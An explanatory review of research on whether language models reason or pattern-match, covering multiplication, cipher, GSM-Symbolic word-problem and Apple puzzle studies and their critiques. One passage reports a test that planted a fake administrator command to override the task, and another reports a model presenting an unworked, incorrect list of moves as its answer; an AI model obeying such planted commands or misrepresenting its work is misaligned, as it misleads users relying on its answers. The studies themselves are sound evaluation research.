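# Reasoning or pattern matching: the dispute over how language models perform on reasoning tasks

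## The two readings and the experiments of 2023

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns to predict text. Its developers split a very large amount of text, mostly from the internet, into tokens (words or parts of words), then adjust the network until it gives high probability to the token that comes next. To write, the model picks a token, adds it to the text and predicts again. This training doesn't specifically target arithmetic or logic, yet the resulting models solve many problems in both. Researchers have disagreed since 2023 about how the models do this, and much of the argument has been about small, exact tasks (multiplication, ciphers, school word problems, puzzles) whose answers anyone can check.

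In some tests the model must give only the answer, while in others it can first write a chain of thought, meaning intermediate text such as the partial products of a long multiplication. The difference matters a lot because a model that has to answer at once must produce the leading digit of a product before it has written any working. Since late 2024 developers have also released reasoning models, which are language models given further training, mostly by reinforcement learning. In this training they are rewarded for solving problems and learn to write a long chain of thought before answering.

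On the pattern-matching reading, models succeed by reusing patterns from their training data and fail where those patterns run out. On the reasoning reading, they carry out general procedures, imperfectly, and many of the reported failures have other causes. Both readings predict that a model will do worse on six-digit multiplication than on three-digit, because a longer problem is further from the training examples and has more steps to get wrong. They differ on how accuracy should fall. If models match patterns, it should drop abruptly once problems are out of distribution, that is, unlike the training examples. If they follow a faulty procedure, it should fall as the number of steps grows, and the wrong answers should look like slips.

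Rare versions of a task make a cleaner test. Shifting letters by two places is no harder than shifting them by three, so a system that uses a general procedure should do about equally well on both, while one that relies on stored patterns should do better on whichever version is more common online. Rewording a problem is a similar test, since new names in a word problem should make little difference to a system that has the method.

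### Multiplication as a graph

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) proposed a specific version of the pattern-matching reading. In their account, transformers, the network design behind nearly all current language models, solve multi-step problems by matching fragments of the solution to fragments from training, and early errors spread to later steps. To test this, they used computation graphs to define exactly what counts as a fragment.

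A computation graph records an algorithm at work on one input. Each node holds a value, and arrows lead into it from the values that went into computing it. For long multiplication the basic operations are multiplying two digits, adding, taking the last digit of a number (mod 10), carrying the rest, and joining digits into a longer number. One way of writing out the graph for 7 × 49 is:

| Operation | Inputs | Value | Layer |
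|---|---|---|---|
| (given) | none | 7, 4, 9 | 0 |
| multiply digits | 7 and 9 | 63 | 1 |
| multiply digits | 7 and 4 | 28 | 1 |
| last digit | 63 | 3 | 2 |
| carry | 63 | 6 | 2 |
| add | 28 and 6 | 34 | 3 |
| join | 34 and 3 | 343 | 4 |

A value's layer is the length of the longest path from it back to an input. The highest layer, here 4, is the depth of the graph, or the longest run of steps that each depend on the one before. Dividing the nine values by the depth gives an average parallelism of 2.25, a rough measure of how much the solver must keep track of at once. The graph grows with the size of the numbers, since multiplying two three-digit numbers takes nine one-digit products before any addition, and multiplying two five-digit numbers takes twenty-five. Dziri and colleagues could also turn a graph into a "scratchpad", a text that lists the steps in a workable order, to show a model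 the whole procedure.

They chose three tasks. The first was multiplying two numbers of up to five digits each. The second was a logic-grid puzzle, known as Einstein's puzzle, which gives clues about a row of houses and asks who lives where, with which car and which favourite sport. The third was a dynamic programming problem, which an algorithm solves by building on the answers to smaller versions of the same problem. The task was to choose numbers from a list of whole numbers, no two of them next to each other in the list, so that their total is as large as possible. From 3, 2, 1, 5, 2, the best choice is 3 and 5. The efficient method works backwards through the list. At each position it takes the largest of three totals: the best total from the next position on (skipping this number), this number plus the best total from two positions on (taking it), or zero.

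Between January and May 2023, the group tested GPT-4, ChatGPT, GPT-3 and two other models on these problems. With no worked examples in the prompt (the "zero-shot" setting), GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right and ChatGPT got 55%. *Beyond Accuracy* (Patil, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4 scored 4% on four-digit multiplications in the same study. On all three tasks, accuracy fell from near perfect on the smallest problems to near zero on the largest. Adding solved examples to the prompt barely helped. Examples with scratchpads helped GPT-4 at most sizes, but the benefit shrank to nothing as problems grew.

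To test whether the models had simply seen too little multiplication, the group fine-tuned GPT-3, training it further on about 1.8 million products of up to four digits by two and three digits by three. Accuracy was close to perfect on unseen problems of those sizes but dropped steeply on larger ones. After fine-tuning on scratchpads, with products up to three digits by two, the model scored near-perfectly inside the training range and failed completely on wider or deeper graphs. The group then spent about $50,000 continuing the question-and-answer training far past the point where accuracy levelled off. Networks sometimes generalise suddenly after such long training, but this one did not.

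Where did the correct answers come from, then? Part of the explanation is that some digits of a product are easy to get without multiplying. Dziri and colleagues measured this with relative information gain,

RelativeIG(Y, X) = [H(Y) − H(Y | X)] / H(Y),

where H is entropy, the uncertainty about a quantity. The result is 1 if knowing X settles Y and 0 if it tells nothing. The last digits of the two factors settle the last digit of the product completely. The two first digits give about 0.79 of the information about the first digit of the product. For the second-to-last digit, knowing the two last digits gives only about 0.10. Models had indeed learned these shortcuts, and often got the ends of a number right when the whole was wrong.

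The paper drew its thesis from comparing whole fragments of a model's written working with the training data. For each value in the working, the group took the subgraph of everything that fed into it and counted how often an identical subgraph occurred in the training data. In both multiplication and dynamic programming, the counts were significantly higher for problems the model got right than for problems it got wrong.

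Dziri and colleagues acknowledge that this is a correlation, and they had no access to the models' internal activity. A learned procedure could produce the same correlation if each of its steps became more reliable the more often it came up in training. The breakdown of errors also fits a learned procedure fairly well. Dziri and colleagues separated local errors, where a step goes wrong although its inputs are right, from propagation errors, where the model performs a step correctly on inputs that are already wrong. Propagation errors were usually more common, much as in long multiplication by hand, where one wrong carry leads to errors in later steps.

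Two results are harder to reconcile with the reasoning reading. A model trained on the written-out method multiplied three-digit by two-digit numbers almost perfectly but could not extend the method to larger problems. In four-digit by two-digit multiplication, a size outside the scratchpad training, 82.3% of the correct final answers came with at least one error in the written working, so those answers cannot have depended on the working in the way the scratchpad implies. Together, these results are good evidence that fine-tuned GPT-3 had not learned long multiplication. The paper makes the further claim that transformers in general cannot learn it, and supports this with a theoretical bound on compounding errors that came up again in the 2025 dispute over Apple's puzzles.

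### Common ciphers and rare ones

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) began with how language models are trained rather than with the tasks they are tested on. Biologists often explain an animal's abilities by the problems it evolved to solve. Clark's nutcracker, which stores thousands of seeds a year, has a better spatial memory than the scrub jay, which relies on stored seeds much less. The corresponding problem for a language model is predicting the next word of internet text, and McCoy and colleagues expected this training to affect how models perform even on tasks that have nothing to do with prediction.

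They predicted that models would do better on tasks that appear often in internet text than on equally complex tasks that appear rarely, because networks learn better from more examples. They also predicted that models would do better when the correct answer is a probable piece of text, and somewhat better when the input is probable. They expected the effect of the input to be weaker because it arises only where the model needs experience with that particular input.

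The prediction about answers rests on Bayes' rule. Finding the most probable output for a given input means maximising

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output).

In a deterministic task such as decoding a cipher, only one output fits the input. The first factor is zero for every other candidate, so it shouldn't matter how common the answer is. But a network estimates that factor imperfectly, so several candidates keep some probability and the second factor affects which one it chooses. When GPT-4 decoded a sentence about people building "a bridge of their owl", it wrote "own" instead of "owl". Suppose, with invented numbers, that its estimate of the first factor favoured "owl" three to one, but that "own" is a thousand times more likely at that point in ordinary English. The product then favours "own" by more than 300 to one. McCoy and colleagues claim only that the network should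 behave like a system that performs this calculation, not that it actually performs it.

Shift ciphers suit the test because all shifts are nearly equally difficult, but some are more common in web text than others. A shift of 13 turns "stay" into "fgnl", and decoding moves each letter back 13 places. Online forums use this shift to hide spoilers, Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and tutorials often start with a shift of 1. These are the three most common shifts in a large sample of web text. GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences at a shift of 1, 76% at a shift of 3 and about half at a shift of 13. At each of the other 22 shifts it scored below 3%. The table gives some of GPT-4's results from 2023, which do not describe current models.

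| What varied | Task | Favourable case | Unfavourable case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task frequency | Decoding a cipher | shift of 3: 76% | shift of 2: 2% |
| Task frequency | Sorting words | alphabetical: 80% | reverse alphabetical: 32% |
| Output probability | Decoding a shift of 13 | likely sentence: 51% | unlikely sentence: 13% |
| Output probability | Reversing a list of words | likely sentence: 97% | unlikely sentence: 53% |
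| Input probability | Encoding with a shift of 13 | likely sentence: 21% | unlikely sentence: 11% |

The unlikely sentences were scrambled strings of words, and the likely ones came from a news site. A control with numbers suggests that reverse order is not in itself harder for a model. Web text mentions ascending and descending order about equally often, and GPT-4 sorted numbers almost equally well both ways (82% and 80%). Its mistakes on the cipher also suggest a bias toward likely text. At a shift of 10, where it could barely decode the cipher, it sometimes produced famous lines, including the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy. The result for a shift of 13 does not fit the pattern. That shift is by far the most common of the three in the sample, yet GPT-4 did worse on it than on the other two, and McCoy and colleagues can only suggest that its training text had a different mix of shifts.

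Their claim is narrower than many summaries of it. They argue that some tasks are harder for language models than others, and they explicitly do not claim that models are incapable of the hard ones. For that reason, they saw no need to use the best available prompts. They accept that step-by-step prompting can raise accuracy substantially, and they count that sensitivity to the prompt as another sign of next-word prediction.

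A model that is sensitive to probability may still be following a procedure, and a later study of the same cipher found signs of both. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) had GPT-4 decode single words letter by letter, which raised its average accuracy from almost nothing to 32%. Accuracy varied from 26% to 70% with the probability of the answer, and it jumped at the familiar shift of 13, which looks like memorisation. But it also fell as the shift grew and recovered between 20 and 25, as if the model took the short way round the alphabet (a shift of 25 back is a shift of 1 forward). Memorisation alone would not explain that pattern. When the group posed the same problem in numbers instead of letters, GPT-4 was nearly perfect. They concluded that it combined memorisation with a noisy, probabilistic kind of genuine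 reasoning.

### Retests from 2024 to 2026

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) reran part of their test set on a preview of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The accuracy gap between common and rare tasks had almost closed. GPT-4 had formed acronyms from the first letters of words 76% of the time and from the second letters 3% of the time; o1 scored 100% and 99.9%. Scores near 100% can hide a difference, so the group made two of the tasks harder, and the gap reappeared. o1 was better at sorting lists alphabetically than in reverse when every word began with "i", and better at decoding a letter shift of 13 than a shift of 12 when the sentences were less likely. It also used far more tokens on the rare cipher and the rare acronyms, even where accuracy was equal.

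The effect of output probability persisted more clearly. On the cipher, o1 scored 92% when the answer was most probable and 47% when it was least probable. McCoy and colleagues suggest two possible sources of the effect. The process of generating text may be biased towards likely text, and a model that considers several lines of thought may select the one whose answer looks plausible.

Some evidence for the second comes from *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (Musawi and Lu, 2025), which tested models on a shift cipher with both English and nonsense words. The chains of thought of two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, repeatedly included doubts about the decoded text because it was not English, and QwQ-32B often hit its token limit without giving an answer. DeepSeek-R1 failed all five attempts to encode one pair of nonsense words, but four of the answers only swapped two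 neighbouring letters and the other had a single wrong letter. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, decoded English text with 100% accuracy at a shift of 3 and 68% at a shift of 9. On nonsense it never passed 40% at any reported shift, yet every program it wrote for the cipher worked. Musawi and Lu take this as a sign that it had memorised the code, but it could equally have learned the method and been bad at carrying it out letter by letter.

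Rare shifts are no longer much of an obstacle for reasoning models. In *Strategy-Induct*, Chen, Huang and Chen (2026) tested all 25 shifts with a simple step-by-step prompt. OpenAI's o3-mini, at its highest effort setting, decoded 98.4% of words, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4o and 44.2% for Llama 3.1 405B. But all the words came from the most probable group, so the test adds nothing to the o1 results on the effect of unlikely answers. The scores also depend on the prompt. When o3-mini was prompted to state a strategy first, its score fell to 24.6%, which Chen and colleagues attribute to answers in the wrong format.

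Performance on multiplication has changed even more. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that most models now solve over 90% of three-digit problems without writing any steps, but that frontier models cannot solve five-digit problems this way. Models can multiply much longer numbers when they are allowed to write out their working. In *LLM Mental Math*, an informal test by sanand0 (2025, updated June 2026), GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each solved seven problems in five out of five attempts, the largest of which multiplied two nine-digit numbers. No model had solved that largest problem in May 2025, but its answer key contained a rounding error at the time, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Better scores do not decide between the two readings, because developers may have trained their models on longer multiplication problems, and outsiders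 cannot check.

Wrong answers are more informative. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave small open models 16,991 multiplications to answer directly. When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the digit it gave still matched the right one in being odd or even in 92.7% of cases, where guessing would give about 44%. Its wrong answers were also only 1.1% off on average. So the model had computed the product's rough size and whether certain digits were even, but not its exact value, which is neither long multiplication nor recall of a stored answer. The pattern was weaker in two other Qwen models and absent from the Llama and Gemma models tested, so it is probably weak evidence about language models in general.

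Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, did something similar with addition, using larger models and numbers of up to 100 digits. Without running code, every model's accuracy fell well below 100%. Two kinds of slip accounted for 87.9% of the errors of Claude Opus 4.1, 92.4% of those of Gemini 2.5 Pro and 62.9% of those of GPT-5. One is a missed or unnecessary carry in a borderline column, where the digits add up to 9 or 10. These carry errors occurred largely at random and independently of one another, as slips in a procedure would. The other is misalignment, in which the answer begins as the correct sum would if one number were shifted a few places sideways. A model adding in columns could easily make this mistake, but it is hard to see how one recalling sums from its training data would. Still, models sometimes added longer numbers more reliably than shorter ones. Bie and colleagues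 trace part of this to the way models split long numbers into tokens, which has no counterpart in addition on paper.

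## Reworded school arithmetic: GSM-Symbolic and its re-analysis

The dispute then moved to school word problems, in which the solver has to work out which calculations to do before doing them. The usual source was GSM8K, a public set of more than 8,000 questions from 2021 that need only the four basic operations. By 2024 the best models answered about 95% of its test questions correctly. But the questions and answers had been online for three years, and some models had probably been trained on them. Such data contamination makes a high score hard to interpret, because a model can answer correctly from memory.

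In the Apple study *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) tried to get round this by turning 100 GSM8K test questions into templates, with blanks for names and numbers, and filling in each template 50 times. In one of the original questions, Sophie gets out 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings for her nephew, then buys a tube of bouncy balls that brings the total to 62 toys. The tube must have held 62 − (31 + 8 + 9) = 14 balls. In the template, the name, the relative and all the numbers can change. One variant has Valeria with 71 blocks, 47 stuffed animals, 30 rings and a total of 238, so the same steps give an answer of 90.

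The group tested 25 models on the resulting 5,000 questions, arranged as 50 sets of 100. Each prompt contained eight solved examples, and the models wrote out their working. Other versions added one or two clauses that made the problem longer. Another, called GSM-NoOp for "no operation", added a clause that looked relevant but did not affect the answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two of the strongest models, o1-preview and GPT-4o, and three small open ones.

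| Model | Original 100 | New names and numbers | One added clause | Two added clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 68.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 64.8 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 63.4 | 37.5 | 18.0 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesized that current models are "not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and instead try to reproduce reasoning steps from their training data. The small models' results fit this hypothesis much better than the large models' results. GPT-4o did not get worse when the names and numbers changed, and o1-preview still did well with two added relevant clauses. Only the irrelevant clauses greatly reduced every model's accuracy.

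### How much of the change is chance?

Accuracy varied from one set of 100 variants to the next. Phi-3.5-mini's best and worst sets were about 15 points apart and Gemma2-9b's more than 12, which Mirzadeh and colleagues found striking, since only names and numbers differed. But a test of 100 questions is a noisy measurement. If a model answers each of n questions correctly with probability p, the standard error of its score, roughly how far the score typically lands from the model's true accuracy, is

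√(p(1 − p)/n).

For a model with 90% accuracy on 100 questions, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/100) = 0.03, or 3 points. Such a model would score outside the range from 84% to 96% about one time in twenty. For Phi-3.5-mini, which averaged 82%, the standard error is nearly 4 points, and chance alone would put the best and worst of 50 sets about 17 points apart. The observed gap was slightly smaller. The standard error also grows as accuracy falls towards 50%, so scores should vary somewhat more on harder questions, regardless of how the models answer them.

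The same noise affects the drop from the original questions. A model's average on the variants comes from 5,000 answers, but its score on the originals comes from only 100. Mirzadeh and colleagues used a significance test that treats the original score as exact, and found most of the drops they tested significant. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov allowed for chance in both scores in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2024). They found that only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the variants, and one did significantly better. Taking the models together, they found weak evidence of a general decline.

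In a revised version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under these assumptions, but they reject the assumptions. In their view, a true reasoner that solves the original question should also solve every copy of it with new names, so its results should hardly vary. Gemma2-9b's results did vary. But the standard is demanding, because a system that follows the right procedure and makes occasional mistakes would also fail it, and on the reasoning reading, models are systems of this kind.

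### Contamination or harder arithmetic

Changing only the names hardly lowered scores. Gemma2-9b scored 87% on the original questions, 89% with new names, 83% with new numbers and 79% with both. Contamination would produce a pattern like this, since a memorised answer is still correct when Sophie becomes Valeria but not when the numbers change. But contamination would not show that a model doesn't know how to solve the problems. Memorised answers inflate the score on the originals, so the variants are the fairer test, and the three small models in the table still solved about 80% of the variants.

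Harder arithmetic would also explain why new numbers lowered accuracy more than new names did. In the toy template, the total is at least 100 and the answer is at least 85, so it cannot generate Sophie's original problem, in which the total is 62 and the answer is 14. Ivanova and colleagues measured how reliably Phi-3.5-mini adds numbers of different lengths, and estimated that the model would get all three sums in the toy problem right 82.1% of the time with Apple's ranges and 86.6% of the time with ranges close to the original. This 4.5-point difference is most of the model's 5.9-point drop, although the estimate comes from a single template.

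Arithmetic is a weaker explanation for some other models. When Mirzadeh and colleagues changed only the numbers, Phi-3-medium scored 89%, the same as on the originals, but it fell to 82.5% when they changed the names as well. They also checked the equations in Gemma2-9b's answers and found that 98.3% were correct on the variants, against 98.9% on GSM8K. That difference is too small to account for a drop of 8 points.

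Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, tested both chance and number size by running 20 of the open models again. They analysed the answers with a mixed model, a statistical method that allows for the fact that some questions are harder than others. Fifty answers to fifty versions of the toy problem are not fifty independent pieces of evidence, because a model that cannot handle the problem will fail most of them. The mixed model therefore gives each of the 100 questions its own baseline difficulty and estimates whether being a variant changes the chance of success on top of that:

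log-odds(correct) = a + b × variant + u(question).

Here "variant" is 0 for an original question and 1 for a rewritten one, u is the question's baseline, and b is the effect of interest. To see how much b depended on which questions were chosen, the group randomly redrew the 100 questions 2,000 times, allowing repeats, and estimated b each time.

The change was significant at the usual 5% level for only 8 of the 20 models. After a correction for running 20 tests, only phi-2's drop, from 60% to 40%, remained significant. Some of the original figures also could not be reproduced. Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported a 24-point drop for Gemma-7b, but the drop was only 0.3 points in the rerun. The larger figure may have been a copying error, because their table gives Gemma-7b and its instruction-trained version exactly the same score on the variants, despite a 17-point difference on the original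 questions.

Długosz and colleagues then compared the whole numbers in the two sets of questions and found that those in the variants were significantly larger, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had written that the range did not increase significantly. To measure a question's number load, Długosz and colleagues added up the base-10 logarithms of its whole numbers, which gives 5.1 for Sophie's problem and 7.4 for Valeria's. When they added this measure to the mixed model alongside the variant effect, four of the eight significant changes were no longer significant.

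These results weaken the original claim but do not rule out a real drop in performance. Nineteen of the 20 models scored lower on the variants, though often only slightly, and with only 100 original questions, a real drop of several points can easily fail to reach statistical significance. Controlling for the size of the numbers shrank the four effects but did not remove them. For gemma-2b, the odds of a correct answer on a variant were 0.42 times the odds on an original before the control and 0.49 times after it.

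The eight models also seem to have failed for different reasons. Długosz and colleagues tested them with four other prompt formats, two of which had the model write a short Python program to do the arithmetic. Phi-2's drop disappeared with both Python formats, which suggests that it struggled mostly with calculation. Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B showed a significant drop only with the original prompt. The group found no explanation for this except the reuse of learned patterns, but they add that extreme sensitivity to formatting could produce the same result.

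The re-analysis covers only open models of up to 27 billion parameters (the adjustable values in the network). It leaves out OpenAI's models and the tests with added or irrelevant clauses, where the drops were largest.

### Added clauses

In one original question, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs $31. The first added clause lowers the rate to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, which brings the call to $24. The second gives a 25% discount on bills over $10, which brings it to $18. Accuracy fell faster with the second clause than with the first, and Mirzadeh and colleagues took this as support for their hypothesis, since the number of steps grows only steadily. They concede, however, that one clause does not always add exactly one step. The discount requires a comparison and a percentage calculation that the shorter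 versions do not.

Most of Gemma2-9b's errors on the longest questions must have come from setting up the wrong calculation, because slips in calculation were too rare to explain the fall in accuracy. On these questions, 97.1% of the equations it wrote were correct. At that rate, about 84% of six-equation solutions would be correct, but the model's accuracy was 42%. This is a real weakness in the small models, but the o1-preview results show that not all language models had it, even in 2024.

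### Irrelevant clauses

In the best-known GSM-NoOp question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but o1-mini and Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Accuracy on GSM-NoOp was lower than on the full GSM8K test by 65.7 points for Phi-3-mini, 32.0 for GPT-4o and 17.5 for o1-preview. Ivanova and colleagues confirmed that the drops were statistically significant for all 25 models.

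The main rival explanation is that the models took the clause as a hint. School problems seldom mention a number that the solver doesn't need. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that models have therefore learned to turn every statement into an operation without understanding it. But a solver who understood the problem could also infer that the writer meant the clause to matter. This explanation is more plausible for some of the published examples than for others. One asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of them, which makes the donation look like a condition, and o1-preview left out the donated items. Another asks what Liam should pay now for school supplies and mentions that they were 10% cheaper last year. o1-preview took 10% off, which is hard to call a reasonable reading.

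A further experiment is hard to explain as simple copying. Mirzadeh and colleagues replaced the eight solved examples with eight solved variants of the same question, without the irrelevant clause, so that a model could succeed by repeating the steps shown. Llama3-8B's accuracy stayed at about 19%, while that of the weaker Mistral-7b-v0.1 rose from 16% to 62%. A model might ignore the examples because it treated the irrelevant clause as a deliberate change to the problem, or because it always used every number in a question.

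*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) reports a more direct test of the hint explanation, using GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 in March 2026. Apple had not released the GSM-NoOp questions, so Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses, 945 of which were usable. With all 945, accuracy fell about as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then screened the clauses and kept only the 117 it classed as truly irrelevant. It rejected, for example, a remark that three of a player's baskets were later confirmed as two-pointers instead of three-pointers, which plausibly changes the points total. On the questions that remained after this screening, accuracy fell by 0 to 2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

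This is good evidence that ambiguous clauses can produce a drop like Apple's, but weaker evidence that they caused Apple's drop, because nobody outside Apple can check how many of the original clauses were ambiguous. The filter may also have favoured easy cases, since other models can probably ignore a clause that one model identifies as irrelevant. A second model used as a judge kept 36% of the clauses rather than 12%, but the drop was still indistinguishable from zero.

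### Newer models on the same problems

In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) made 4,473 altered versions of the same 100 original questions, with changes such as paraphrases, typing errors and irrelevant sentences. On the unaltered questions, the reasoning model o4-mini scored 98% and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 94%. With irrelevant sentences added, they scored 97% and 95% on a measure that gives more weight to heavily altered questions, while GPT-4o-mini fell from 89% to 68%. All four models in the study date from 2024 and 2025 and are well behind the best models of late 2026. The altered questions also keep their original numbers, so a memorised answer would still be correct and the high scores cannot rule out contamination.

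Every model had trouble with two kinds of change. The first added conflicting instructions, such as a supposed administrator's command to override the task, though wrong answers there may only mean that the model obeyed the command. The second was a premise that made the question impossible to answer. Models identified missing essential information 92% to 95% of the time, but o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini identified an impossible premise in only 7% to 8% of cases. In the rest, they typically did the arithmetic and gave a number.

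## Apple's puzzle study of 2025 and the replies to it

In June 2025 several of the same Apple researchers moved from word problems to puzzles, which have a few explicit rules that stay the same as the puzzles get longer. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) concluded that reasoning models "fail to develop generalizable problem-solving capabilities". Critics objected within days. In November the group published a revised version that added an appendix of replies and dropped the tests of Tower of Hanoi with more than 12 disks and River Crossing with six or more pairs of people.

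Apple's researchers chose puzzles partly to avoid contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data. They suspected it in the 2024 questions of the AIME, an American mathematics competition, because models scored lower on the 2025 questions than on the 2024 ones, while people scored higher.

### Four puzzles of adjustable size

| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves | Accuracy near zero from about |
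|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 | 8 or 9 disks |
| Checker Jumping | Make n red and n blue checkers change sides by sliding or jumping into one empty space | (n + 1)² − 1 | 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Take n actors and their n agents across a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there too | 11 for three pairs | 3 pairs |
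| Blocks World | Rearrange n blocks from two stacks into one | roughly proportional to n | 30 blocks or fewer |

For each puzzle and size, Shojaee and colleagues collected 25 answers from each model and allowed up to 64,000 tokens per answer. The main comparisons were between Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning mode ("thinking") on and off, and between the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and its ordinary counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. A program checked each answer by replaying its moves, and a single illegal move made the whole answer wrong.

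On small puzzles, the models without thinking did at least as well as the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On large ones, the accuracy of both kinds collapsed to near zero, though thinking delayed the collapse. The chains of thought grew longer as the puzzles grew, but near the collapse they became shorter, even though most of the token budget was unused. This shortening was clearest in OpenAI's o3-mini. On small puzzles, Claude often found a solution early and then went on to try wrong ones. It found the solution late on medium-sized puzzles and never found one on large puzzles.

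### Output limits and unfinished lists

The most widely shared reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), in which Lawsen credits the language model Claude Opus with most of the writing. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Lawsen meant it as a joke, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it an "error-ridden joke" in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*. Some of its objections may still be correct, and Apple later dropped the cases that two of them concern.

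One objection is that the answers were too long to write. The first version of the comment assumed that a model would write out its whole list of moves again at every step. The number of tokens then grows with the square of the number of moves, and a budget of 64,000 runs out at six or seven disks, suspiciously close to the observed collapse. Readers pointed out that models don't do this, and Lawsen corrected the estimate. At about 10 tokens per move, one complete list takes

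10 × (2ⁿ − 1) tokens,

which is about 2,550 for 8 disks, 41,000 for 12 and 82,000 for 13. So the limit does rule out 13 disks or more, but Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before it. Marcus, in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, had made the same point in defence of the study: the objection is partly true of the longest puzzles, but 8 disks need only 255 moves.

Shojaee and colleagues add that an answer cut off for lack of space should be correct up to the cut, but the models went wrong much earlier. With 8 disks, the first illegal move typically came at around move 40 or 50, and with 10 disks, at around move 100 of 1,023.

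Lawsen's corrected version relies instead on the claim that models choose to stop. As evidence, it quotes a model that cut short a Tower of Hanoi solution "to avoid making this too long". In one replication of Apple's test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote, from 9 disks upwards, that the task would take too many tokens, then gave the correct algorithm and an incorrect list of moves that it had not worked out. This would explain why the chains of thought got shorter and why some errors came early, since a list that was never worked out can go wrong anywhere. But the collapse begins at 7 or 8 disks, so this behaviour can account for only part of it.

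In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tried to remove the length problem by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time. Each new prompt started from the position the model had reached. In ten runs per puzzle size, it still failed consistently from about 8 disks. The number of tokens per request also fell at that point, although no request called for a long answer. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, often making only legal moves but returning repeatedly to earlier positions.

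This is evidence against output length as the main cause. However, the stepwise version adds another difficulty. The textbook solution starts with all the disks on one peg, so a model that starts halfway through, with disks spread over three pegs, has to work out which part of the solution it is in.

### The unsolvable river crossings

The River Crossing objection is correct. The puzzle can be solved for up to three pairs with a two-seat boat, up to five with a three-seat boat, and any number with a four-seat boat. The original study used a three-seat boat for six or more pairs, so it marked models wrong for failing to solve puzzles that have no solution. Lawsen also says that models lost marks for correctly recognising that there was no solution, but gives no examples. This probably did not happen often, since the models in Golsefid's study seldom noticed an impossible premise.

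Shojaee and colleagues removed these cases and replied that their conclusion does not depend on them, because most models already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 crossings. This reasonably defends their claim of a collapse, but it does not explain why 11 crossings should be harder than 100 correct moves in Tower of Hanoi.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested only solvable versions of the river-crossing puzzle, running each ten times. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved it for as many as 100 pairs with a four-seat boat. It also had little trouble with a two-seat boat, the size with which the models Apple tested had failed at three pairs. With a three-seat boat, however, it struggled at four pairs and did worst at five.

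The 100-pair version is long but easy. One couple can stay in the boat and ferry the others over, one couple at a time. Nobody is separated from their partner, so no crossing can break the rule. This takes 99 trips out and 98 back, or 197 crossings. Five pairs with a three-seat boat can cross in 11, but the couples have to split up, and most choices lead to a forbidden grouping. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of difficulty, and Gemini's success with 100 pairs is less impressive than it sounds, because it had to find this method and repeat it without losing count.

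Shojaee and colleagues don't claim that the number of moves measures difficulty across puzzles. They suggest that models had seen few large River Crossing problems in training, which is a version of the pattern-matching reading. River Crossing may also be harder because it requires search, whereas a simple rule gives every move in Tower of Hanoi. However, solutions for three pairs are easy to find online under the older names "jealous husbands" and "missionaries and cannibals", and the replication mentioned above found that models seemed to do much better when the prompt used one of those names. The logic is the same under any name, so this improvement is better evidence of reliance on stored solutions than the collapse is.

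### Programs and supplied algorithms

Lawsen also asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 for a short Lua program that would print the solution for 15 disks. Lawsen reports "very high accuracy", with answers under 5,000 tokens, but notes that there were too few trials for reliable statistics. Lawsen concludes that the models understood the solution and that Apple had tested whether they could write out all the moves.

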